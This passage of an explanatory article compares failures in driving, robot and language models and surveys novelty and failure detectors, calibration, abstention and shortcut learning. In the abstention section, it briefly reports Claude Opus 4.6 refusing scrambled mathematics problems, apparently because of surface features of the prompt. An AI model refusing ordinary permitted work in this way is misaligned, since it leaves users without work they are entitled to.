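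In what Theodoridis and colleagues call a cognitive failure, a probe can recover the right answer from the model's last layer, but the model does not use that information and answers wrongly. When the truck was five metres away, a probe on InternVL3.5's last layer identified which indicator was on almost perfectly, but the model's answers were close to chance. Questions about which way a pedestrian was walking produced more perceptual failures, in which the probe did badly too. Greater distance also made it harder for probes to recover the answers.

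A successful probe might detect information that the model never uses. To check this, the researchers added the probe's weights to a model's activations while it described an image. This could make the model mention a second person or leave out a pedestrian, which is good evidence that the directions found by the probes affect the output. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't recover. The models all had fewer than 4 billion parameters and the main tests used simulated images, so the results may differ for larger models or real images.

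The distinction also applies to other driving models. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ ignored a vehicle it had detected in one case and failed to detect an obstacle in another. Detection is much less likely to fail with a plain text question. The word "Monday" in the altered riddle reaches the language model intact, so a model that answers "horse" has probably failed to use it. A driving model that makes an equivalent mistake may not have detected the change. Because the shared pattern describes only the systems' outputs, a repair that works for one system may do nothing for the other.

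### When the neglected input is the instruction

Robot experiments show vision crowding out language in models that use both, the reverse of what DriveBench might suggest. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, studied VLAs that control robot arms in simulation. With normal instructions, three of these models completed 94% to 97% of their tasks. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1%, π0.5 completed 51.7% and π0 completed 18.5%. The scene alone was often enough to identify the task from training.

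Fang and colleagues then kept the familiar scenes but asked the robot to do a different task that was possible there. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 0.4% of the time and did the old one instead 78.6% of the time. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. As with the altered riddle, the system gave its old response to a familiar-looking case even though one changed detail called for a different response, but here the error was a movement.

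The new tasks may also have been harder, but that can't explain all of the failures. In one group of tasks, the researchers removed the object that the robot had learned to handle and gave the same new instructions. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, because the familiar object had been drawing the robot arm away from the correct object.

The instructions did have some influence. Fang and colleagues computed the robot's action with the instruction (a₁) and without it (a₀), then exaggerated the difference using a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀), where ω above 1 gives the instruction more weight. When a separately trained vision-only model supplied a₀, π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, though the robot still failed most of the time.

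In another robot study, the camera angle overrode the instruction. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right. When the researchers swapped the views, the robot never completed the task it had been told to do. It frequently carried out tasks associated with the camera view instead, scoring 0.73 on a measure of this substitution. The researchers created the link between view and task on purpose, so the result does not show how often such links occur in ordinary training data. But it is an unusually clear example of an irrelevant cue producing a predictable wrong action, which the reworded driving directions were not.

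Driving models may neglect instructions as well. *Less is More* (2025) found instructions such as "follow the road" largely redundant for its driving model in the scenarios tested, and suggests that the model may give them less weight than the camera image. This does little harm in ordinary traffic, where the road usually makes the right action obvious. But the contradictory directions in ICR-Drive roughly halved both models' scores on short routes, so those models did respond to text. Models differ in which input they neglect, so a test that removes only the image will miss cases where a model neglects its instructions.

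### Differences that limit the comparison

A chatbot given a black image has no visual evidence, but a car usually has other sensors. Without its camera, AppleVLM's model still scored 29.8 out of 100, about half its normal score, and without lidar it scored 33.6. DriveBench mostly showed models a single frame, whereas a car on the road also has frames from the previous few seconds. A language model given only a text prompt has no other input against which to check a misleading sentence.

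Physical feedback can make a car's mistakes worse or help correct them. After a wrong turn, the car's surroundings are different and its remaining directions may no longer make sense. But a car that misjudges an obstacle senses it again a fraction of a second later, from closer up, and may still have time to brake. The models in the riddle and DriveBench tests gave one answer to each question and received no new evidence, so their error rate per question can't be compared with a car's error rate per route.

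Some apparent differences between driving and language may be differences in model size or thinking time. Many of the driving results above come from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, while several of the language results come from the largest commercial models. Theodoridis and colleagues chose small models because the computers in vehicles cannot run larger ones. Driving also limits the time available for reasoning. A car travelling at 40 mph would cover about 180 metres during ten seconds of written reasoning.

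The two kinds of system also differ greatly in the range of tasks they are permitted to do. A driving system has a few basic actions, and stopping is nearly always one of them, although stopping on a freeway can be dangerous. People ask language models for almost anything, so it is much harder to define the practised action or to say when a model should decline. Tests often make no allowance for declining. Gangisetty and colleagues required a yes or a no and excluded unclear replies from the accuracy figures, so a model that correctly said it couldn't see the road would have earned no credit.

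## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and likely errors in operation

Allowing a system to stop or decline helps only if something indicates when it should. Novelty detection flags inputs that differ from the training data, while failure detection flags outputs that are likely to be wrong. Researchers have tended to treat these as one task because unfamiliar inputs and errors often occur together, but a model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly or make an error on a familiar one.

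| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A car stops at an ordinary red light. A chatbot solves a famous riddle. | A car at an ordinary junction predicts that an oncoming car will turn, and it goes straight on. A chatbot slips up in routine arithmetic. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A driving model that learned to brake for pedestrians brakes for a zebra. A language model correctly adds two eight-digit numbers that no text has paired before. | A driving model hits a wall with a photograph of a road on it. A chatbot answers "horse" to a riddle that someone has altered. |

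A perfect novelty detector would flag the zebra and the long sum, even though the models handled both correctly, and would miss the errors on familiar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that safety monitors should therefore aim to detect failures, for which novelty is only a proxy.

To test how well novelty detection can stand in for error detection, the researchers combined familiar test images with images of new classes, distorted images or adversarial images. They simulated a perfect novelty detector, which was easy because they knew which images they had added. With images of new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifiers' errors, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. With distorted and adversarial images, it missed more errors and also rejected many right answers. For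 example, one classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary images and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. Flagging every brightened image would discard about four right answers for each error caught.

The 93% also depends on the test sets containing many unfamiliar images. Suppose only one image in 1,000 shows a new class and the classifier is right on 93.7% of the rest. For every 1,000 images, it will make about 63 errors on familiar classes and one on the new class, so a perfect novelty detector will catch one error in 64.

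### How the main scores work

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most scores use numbers that the monitored model already computes. An image classifier ends with one number zₖ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest score is the **maximum softmax probability**, the largest pₖ. A low value means that no class stands out.

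Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 12, 10 and 10 give a top probability of 79%, and so do logits of 2, 0 and 0. The **energy** score also reflects their overall size:

E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energy is −12.2 for the larger logits and −2.2 for the smaller ones. Familiar images tend to produce larger logits, so a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar image.

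Distance scores use the features, the list of numbers f that the network computes just before the logits. For the **Mahalanobis distance**, the developer finds the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

D² = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The matrix gives a gap more weight in directions where familiar features vary less. A gap of 2 adds 1 to D² if the standard deviation in that direction is 2, and 16 if it is 0.5. A simpler **nearest-neighbour** score measures the distance from f to the k-th closest training example. It doesn't assume that each class forms an oval cluster, but the system has to store and search the training examples.

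**Ensemble disagreement** requires several models, usually trained on different samples of the same data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses the variance of their outputs, which for M models with outputs ŷₘ and average ȳ is:

V = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŷₘ − ȳ‖²

Disagreement between models can help distinguish an ambiguous input from one that the training data did not settle. If two models each give "cat" 50% and "dog" 50%, the variance between them is zero, and the picture is probably ambiguous. If one gives "cat" 99% and the other gives "dog" 99%, the average is still 50% for each label, but the variance is high. An ensemble is less useful when all its members learned the same mistake. All four strong models in Fail2Drive hit the wall, so an ensemble of them would probably have kept driving with little disagreement between its members.

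Another family of detectors uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it. These detectors score each input by its **reconstruction error**, the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version, on the assumption that the network rebuilds familiar inputs better. *OOD-RL-Bench* points out that a powerful autoencoder can also rebuild unfamiliar inputs well.

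### What AUROC leaves out

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. If higher scores mean less familiar inputs, the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar images score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5, and perfect ones give 1. For failure detection, each pair consists of a wrong output and a right one.

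A developer has to choose one threshold, so a second measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. The tester sets the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and measures the share of familiar inputs that also trigger an alarm. Many papers report a figure called FPR95 that reverses the roles of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, which is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

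Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose that 1 scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar scenes and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. Out of a million scenes, 1,000 are unfamiliar and the monitor catches 950 of them. It also raises 49,950 false alarms on the 999,000 familiar scenes. Only about 1.9% of its 50,900 alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

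Requiring two monitors to agree would help a lot if their errors were independent. The detection rate would fall to about 90%, but the false alarm rate would fall to 0.25%, and about 27% of the alarms would be correct. Monitors that use the same camera and similar features tend to make the same errors, though, so the real gain would be smaller.

The best score also depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares several scores on small everyday photographs. Averaged over six unfamiliar sets, the AUROC was 0.921 for maximum softmax probability, 0.932 for energy and 0.920 for Mahalanobis distance. On one set of cropped scenes, energy reached 0.991 and Mahalanobis distance 0.885, but on pictures of textures, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.942 and energy 0.889. A developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar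 input to expect can't tell from the averages which score to use.

### The dispute over what novelty scores measure

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection from Guérin and colleagues. They accept that detecting novelty can be a sensible goal, but argue that scores from an ordinary classifier don't measure it. A low softmax probability indicates uncertainty about which known label to assign, and a large feature distance indicates that the model's internal representation of the input is unusual. An input from a completely different source may produce neither.

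In one experiment, a classifier was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and was then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The classifier could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning anything that distinguishes a cat from a dog, so it gave the two animals very similar features.

The problem persisted in larger models. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, scores based on the logits missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. By these scores, uncertainty was also high for familiar photographs that contained several objects, because more than one label was reasonable. The AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6.

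An alarm on a photograph of several objects is a false alarm if the goal is to detect novelty, but it may be useful if the goal is to detect failures, because the classifier is more likely to mislabel such a photograph. The goal also matters for a result on text, where the scores failed to flag over 90% of the sentence pairs from two unfamiliar datasets. One of these datasets, SNLI, has the same task as the training data, so the model may well have answered many of its pairs correctly, in which case failing to flag them would do little harm.

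Several popular remedies had their own problems:

- **Outlier exposure** trains a model to be unsure about a sample of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most benchmarks, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered conditions.
- **An extra "other" class** worked only for things similar to the examples in it. One model learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice.
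- **Ensembles and related methods** became less useful as the amount of familiar data grew, because the data left less room for disagreement about the model's parameters.

The demonstration behind the last point used only a single trained layer and three classes. Large networks can agree on every familiar input and still differ on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement may not disappear in the same way.

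Li, Lu and colleagues also argue that some of the error cannot be removed. They trained a classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. Even with features from the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set was more than 0.05 below a perfect score. However, the classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might have separated the images better.

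Two other papers partly support the criticism. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) added ink marks to images and found that detectors caught the marks more easily when they resembled the part of the image that the model relied on. One feature-based detector had an AUROC of 0.825 for similar marks and 0.562 for dissimilar ones. A model that ignores part of an image is a poor basis for detecting something odd there. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some apparent detection failures are therefore errors in the test, although the paper agrees with Li, Lu and colleagues about the wider problem.

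The most practical response is to use separate scores for novelty and likely error. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this, and accepts an answer only if both scores pass their thresholds. The novelty score helped considerably with very different images, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of everyday objects, but only marginally with unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones. Part of the reported advantage is built into the paper's main measure, which picks the best pair of thresholds on the test data, whereas a deployed system has to fix its thresholds in advance. Adding a second threshold can never lower the result on this measure, because the tester can always set it to accept everything.

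Guérin has since co-written a paper that gives novelty detection a role of its own. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, set out a chain of three monitors for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

1. An operating-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the declared limits.
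2. A novelty monitor compares the image's brightness, saturation, edges and overall complexity with the training images.
3. A failure monitor examines the model's internal features after it has processed the image, and compares them with features from correct detections.

Before the system ran, the team used the operating-domain check to discard the 36% of the 12,212 training images that fell outside the position and angle limits. The novelty check takes little compute and is easy to understand, but false alarms add up across its four properties. If each property flags 1% of familiar images and the flags are independent, about 3.9% of familiar images will trigger an alarm.

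### Why unfamiliar images can have high likelihood

A generative model learns the distribution of its training images and can estimate p(x), the likelihood of any image x. Flagging images with a low p(x) can miss unfamiliar ones, because some generative models assign them a higher likelihood than familiar images.

One reason is that the most likely single outcome can be far from typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and somebody tosses it 100 times. The most likely exact sequence is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with ten tails. But 100 heads comes up only about once in 38,000 sets of 100 tosses, because there are so many sequences with roughly ten tails. A plain, smooth image is somewhat like the run of heads. Each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, so the whole image can get a high likelihood even if nothing like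 it was in the training data.

Likelihood under a model of familiar images also provides only half of the comparison needed to detect unfamiliar ones. By Bayes' rule, the evidence that x is unfamiliar depends on p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar), and the model supplies only the denominator. Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with familiar numbers centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Even a perfect model of the familiar numbers would assign −2 and 2 the same likelihood. But 2 is about 7.4 times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar one.

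A better model of familiar data can therefore be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When Li, Lu and colleagues deliberately made a model of ImageNet features less accurate, it became steadily better at detection. Likelihood can still be a useful score. Some of the best results for driving images come from likelihood models that use features from a large pretrained network instead of raw pixels.

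### Calibration when conditions change

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If a detector is calibrated, about 90% of the objects it detects with 90% confidence are really there. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups outputs by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

A model can be well calibrated on average and badly calibrated in particular conditions. Suppose a detector reports 90% confidence and is right 92% of the time in clear weather and 72% of the time in fog. If a tenth of the images are foggy, its overall accuracy is 90%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If half of them are foggy, its accuracy falls to 82%, but its reported confidence stays at 90%. Recalibrating on the original mix would not reveal the problem, because average confidence and accuracy already match there.

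A driving system often ignores detections below some confidence threshold, which is a safety risk in bad weather because real pedestrians and vehicles may fall below it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover the missed objects, with a guaranteed limit on the average share missed. A lower threshold in fog recovers more real objects but also produces more false detections, which the study also reports.

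A standard way to get such a guarantee is to measure the share of objects missed, R, at different thresholds on n labelled images from the condition in question. The developer then chooses a threshold for which nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) is no greater than the permitted share. The 1/(n + 1) term allows for the small sample. Real bad-weather collections can be very small. Foggy Driving has 101 images, so the term is about one percentage point. The guarantee holds only if the fog on the road is like the fog in the sample, and the car must also recognise which kind of weather it is in.

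### Detecting likely errors in language models

A language model gives a probability to every token it writes, but a low probability may only mean that there were many ways to word the answer. Semantic entropy deals with this by comparing meanings. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, credit the method to a 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues. The system samples several answers to the same question, uses a second model to group those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

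H = −Σ_c p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the five sampled answers are "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Canberra, in the ACT" and "Sydney". If they are treated as five different strings, their entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the highest possible for five answers. If they are grouped by meaning, four are Canberra and one is Sydney, so the entropy is −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or 0.72 bits. If all five were Canberra, this entropy would be zero.

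Semantic entropy detects unstable answers, so it misses errors that a model makes consistently. If a model answers "horse" to the altered riddle every time, its answers have zero entropy, and so do LLaVA-1.5's constant "Going Ahead" answers in DriveBench. The method is also slow because the model has to answer each question several times and another model has to compare the answers.

Asking the model how confident it is takes much less computation, but Huang and colleagues describe the replies as unstable and poorly calibrated. They propose a score that needs only one pass through the model. It treats each number in the last layer as evidence for or against a candidate output, then totals the weight of the supporting evidence, e⁺, and of the opposing evidence, e⁻. For a single candidate, the belief in favour is 1 − exp(−e⁺) and the belief against is 1 − exp(−e⁻). The product of these two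 beliefs measures conflict, and exp(−e⁻) measures ignorance.

If both weights are 2, each belief is 0.86, so conflict is 0.75 and ignorance is 0.14. If both weights are 0.1, conflict is 0.01 and ignorance is 0.90. An ordinary probability could be 50% in both cases. The full method combines these quantities over all the candidates.

Huang and colleagues tested this on four vision-language models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. High conflict was associated with hallucinations, such as descriptions of objects that weren't in the picture, and high ignorance with errors on unfamiliar inputs. Compared with strong existing methods, the conflict score raised AUROC by 10.4% and the ignorance score by 7.5%. These are relative gains, so a 10.4% improvement on an AUROC of 0.70 would bring it to 0.77. The difference between the two kinds of error is probably more useful than these gains,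 because it suggests that a monitor with only one uncertainty score will miss some errors.

A probe can also serve as a failure detector. The developer collects a model's activations f on questions with known answers, labels each of the model's answers right or wrong, and trains a simple classifier with weights w and bias b to estimate the probability of an error as 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·f + b))). The truck-indicator probes of Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that this could catch errors that the model's stated confidence doesn't reveal. But a probe is also a learned model, so if it is trained only on familiar questions, it may fail on unfamiliar ones, where a warning matters most.

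Developers can also train the language model itself to abstain. They can fine-tune it on examples where the right reply is "I don't know", or use reinforcement learning that scores abstaining above a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so it should answer only when p is above c/(1 + c). With c = 3, that threshold is 75%. If wrong answers lose no points, guessing has a higher average score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

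This works only if the model's estimate of p is reasonable on unfamiliar questions. Otherwise it may learn to abstain in response to some surface feature of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals of scrambled mathematics problems may be an example. The models that described missing pictures, however, could have avoided that mistake without estimating p, because ordinary software can check whether a file is attached.

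### Input monitors for driving

Driving monitors must handle strange objects and changes in the whole scene. A benchmark presented in April 2026 tested nine novelty detectors on simulated and real driving images, with three kinds of artificial weather and four kinds of adversarial attack. Detectors based on feature distance did best overall, closely followed by those that estimate probability density. Detectors based on reconstruction error were less consistent. But all the unfamiliar images were altered copies, so the ranking may not apply to strange objects or odd behaviour on the road.

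In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) included strange objects in their tests. They took features from large pretrained vision models and fitted a distribution to the features of Cityscapes, a collection of ordinary street scenes. The best version combined Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, with a normalizing flow. The flow learns a reversible transformation from the features to a standard bell curve, which makes it possible to calculate a likelihood for each new image.

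In the table, "missed" is the share of unfamiliar images that passed when the threshold let 95% of familiar ones through.

| Monitor | Real obstacles on the road | Objects edited into street scenes | Thick artificial fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | AUROC 0.50, 97% missed | 0.50, 97% missed | 0.49, 99% missed |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68, 78% missed | 0.49, 91% missed | 0.57, 88% missed |
| GradNorm, which uses the model's gradients | 0.80, 43% missed | 0.45, 94% missed | 0.98, 6% missed |
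| Same network design as Grounding DINO's, trained on ImageNet | 0.86, 44% missed | 0.91, 53% missed | 0.92, 35% missed |
| Grounding DINO | 0.95, 16% missed | 0.99, 2% missed | 1.00, 0% missed |

The energy score did no better than chance here, although it did well on small photographs. It was monitoring a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, and Keser and colleagues suggest that a small, local oddity may hardly affect such a model's logits. The ImageNet-trained network shared Grounding DINO's design but missed far more, so broader pretraining probably accounts for much of the improvement. This is reasonable evidence against the view that novelty scores can't work, because the features came from a separate model that had learned about far more than the driving task.

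The monitor was less reliable in milder or more natural conditions. It missed 36% of images with thin artificial fog and 35% of those with real rain, but only 8% with real fog, 4% with snow and 2% at night. Missing thin fog may not matter much if the driving model still drives well in it.

The results for strange objects also need some caution because the images of real obstacles came from a different set of recordings, and the monitor may have responded partly to other differences between the two sets. The edited images avoid this problem because they use the original street scenes, but the editing may have left traces that a real object would not.

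Keser and colleagues also tested whether their novelty score predicted errors. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German streets, and ran them on images from India. Accuracy is usually measured as the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area and averaged over classes. One model reached 43.6% on all the Indian images and 49.4% on the quarter that scored as most similar to the training data. The score did pick out easier images, but discarding the other three quarters raised accuracy by less than six points. Many familiar-looking images still caused errors, as Guérin and colleagues would expect.

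VLMs can be used to look for things that don't make sense in a scene, such as traffic lights on the back of a truck. *SAVANT* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 30 VLMs could recognize anomalous traffic scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 70% of the anomalies, and 94% of the scenes it flagged were anomalous, but it took an average of 24.9 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car.

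An older Gemini model's detection rate rose from 62% to 90% with optimised prompts that asked it to describe the street, the infrastructure, the moving objects and the environment before judging the scene. Brusnicki and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters that needs only one query. It caught 90.8% of anomalies, and 96.7% of its alarms were correct.

That last figure comes from a test in which half of the scenes were anomalous, and it implies a false-alarm rate of about 3.1%. At that rate, if only 1 scene in 1,000 were anomalous, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be correct. The labels may also have favoured VLMs, because a Gemini model drafted them and two people then corrected them.

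### From an alarm to a fallback

A warning helps only if the system has a suitable fallback. A car can slow down and leave more room, switch to a simpler planner, ask a remote assistant for help or pull over. The research models in Fail2Drive had no such fallback. A language model can ask a question, look something up, hand the task to a person or decline.

The later steps can fail even after a successful warning. This happened at the flooded road in San Antonio, and in Austin when a remote assistant misjudged the school bus. A better novelty score would not have prevented either mistake.

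Needless fallbacks make a system less available. Dario and colleagues evaluate a monitor on three measures. Safety gain reflects the errors it catches, residual hazard reflects the errors it misses, and availability cost reflects the correct outputs it rejects. Suppose a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 40 of those errors along with 95 correct outputs. The safety gain comes from the 40 errors caught, the residual hazard from the 10 missed, and the availability cost from the 95 correct outputs rejected.

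A self-driving car that stops needlessly delays its passengers and blocks traffic, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Needless questions from cars also take up staff time. If 3,000 cars each sent one question an hour, and each question took a minute to answer, 50 people would be busy all the time.

False alarms accumulate quickly because a monitor checks so many images. At ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate gives 1,800 false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about four or five an hour if the errors were independent, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so a shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next. Waiting for two more images also takes a fifth of a second, during which a car at 40 mph travels about 3.6 metres.

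How reliable an alarm needs to be depends on the fallback. If a missed failure does harm L and a needless fallback does harm c, the fallback is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above c/(c + L). If a failure is 100 times as harmful as slowing down unnecessarily, the car should slow down whenever the probability of failure is above about 1%. An alarm could be good enough even if only 1.9% of its warnings are for scenes that really are unfamiliar, provided the model would fail in most of those scenes. If it would fail in only half of them, the probability of failure drops to about 0.9%, just below the threshold. An emergency stop on a freeway is far more harmful than slowing down, so it needs much stronger evidence.

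A chatbot that declines to answer usually causes less disruption, since the user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. The disruption is greater when the model is working as an agent and stops halfway through a task, for example after moving half of the files in a folder.

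## Whether the failures have a common cause

Language models and self-driving systems may share failure patterns because they learn in similar ways. The argument has five steps:

1. Both kinds of system learn by fitting regularities in data.
2. Many different rules fit the same training data equally well.
3. Training favours the rules that are easiest to learn, which may not include the one the developer intended.
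4. On unfamiliar inputs, the easy rule and the intended rule give different outputs.
5. The observed failures are the kind that an easy rule would produce. For example, a driving model swerves around a mailbox as if it were a traffic cone, and a chatbot gives the old answer to an altered riddle.

It is fairly uncontroversial that the learned parts of both systems fit regularities, though a self-driving car also runs a lot of hand-written software. The claims about what training favours and how well the failures match need more evidence.

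### Cummings's comparison and the opposing view

Missy Cummings argues in IEEE Spectrum that the failures have a common cause, because the AI in vehicles is "based on the same principles" as ChatGPT. In her account, one system guesses the next word and the other guesses the next steering input, both give heavy weight to recent words or actions, and neither understands the situation. Her examples include phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, the American regulator had received 758 complaints about this problem in Teslas. Cummings compares this unpredictability to that of a chatbot whose reply changes when a user reorders the words of a prompt.

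She also calls the cause of phantom braking a mystery, so phantom braking can't show that cars and chatbots fail for the same reason. Her description applies much better to an end-to-end model that imitates human drivers than to a conventional driving stack, in which only some stages learn from data.

Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on transport technology for more than 50 years, sees "fundamental differences" between language models and driving. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, he mostly discusses the consequences of errors. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 3.6 million hours of driving (411 years non-stop) and one injury crash per 61,000 hours (seven years). Shladover argues that software this dependable can't rely on machine learning alone and needs explicit algorithmic guardrails.

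The two views are compatible, because a car and a chatbot could learn in the same way and still need very different levels of reliability. Guardrails make even more sense if Cummings is right, because a hand-written limit on the car's path may not share the learned model's mistakes. To refute her, Shladover would need evidence that the models learn differently, but he doesn't give any.

### Shortcut learning

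*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-developed account of a common cause. It defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new examples of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. Standard tests use new examples of the same kind, so they can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

In one experiment, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. How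 easy a rule is to learn therefore depends on the design of the network as well as the data.

Geirhos and colleagues describe similar failures in real applications. A pneumonia detector learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, partly from a metal token in the picture, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate. BERT, an early language model, could do better than chance on a test of argument comprehension by checking for the word "not".

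Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, give a formal definition for robots that follow written instructions. Let T be the instructed task, U the visual information needed to carry it out, Z an irrelevant visual cue and A the action. The intended and shortcut policies are:

π_intended(A | U, T) and π_shortcut(A | U, Z)

A model can learn the shortcut when the cue Z carries information about the task T in the training data, written I_train(T; Z) > 0. Suppose a robot places a cube on the left in half of its demonstrations and on the right in the other half, and the background is always brown for "left" and white for "right". The background then carries one full bit of information about the task. A policy that relies on the background gives the same action in every demonstration as the intended policy, so fitting the data can't favour the intended one.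 If the background matched the task only 90% of the time, it would carry about 0.53 bits, and a robot that relied on it would be wrong in a tenth of the demonstrations.

To find out which policy a robot has learned, researchers swap the pairings, for example by asking for "left" against a white background. If the robot moves the cube to the right, it has followed the background instead of the instruction. If it drops the cube, the failure probably has another cause. The theory is testable because it predicts a particular wrong action.

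### Causal confusion in imitation

A model that imitates people can mistake an effect of their actions for a cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can predict braking in recordings of human driving from the light alone. But when the model is driving, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so it may never brake for a pedestrian. The model would drive better if the dashboard were hidden, even though it would have less information.

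They also cite an experiment that compared two driving models in a realistic video game. Only one model received the car's recent positions. It predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better), but it drove worse, with an average of 6.5 collisions against 3.4, and 2.9 interventions against 1.3. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so they are weak evidence alone, but the model without the recent positions also did better on the distance measure.

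Two common forms of this problem involve the recent past. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies models that learn to repeat their previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the inertia problem, in which a model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recording has ten frames a second, "stay stopped" is right for 299 of the 300 frames and wrong only when the light turns green.

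More recordings of the same kind don't help if the misleading cue predicts the driver's action in all of them. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a case in which copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut. The paper notes that other researchers attribute such failures to covariate shift instead of causal confusion. The explanations overlap because the car's own actions change what it sees, which can expose its reliance on the wrong cue.

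### Sparse data in the long tail

A simpler cause of some failures may be that the training data contained few or no examples of the right response. In Fail2Drive's training scenarios, a car could get past every obstacle, so nothing taught the models to wait at a wall.

Even when the training data includes some rare cases, a model may gain little from learning them. Suppose a developer has 10,000 recordings of blocked lanes, and the right response is to steer around the obstacle in 9,990 of them and to wait in the other ten. A model that always steers around the obstacle is right 99.9% of the time, so learning when to wait can improve its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

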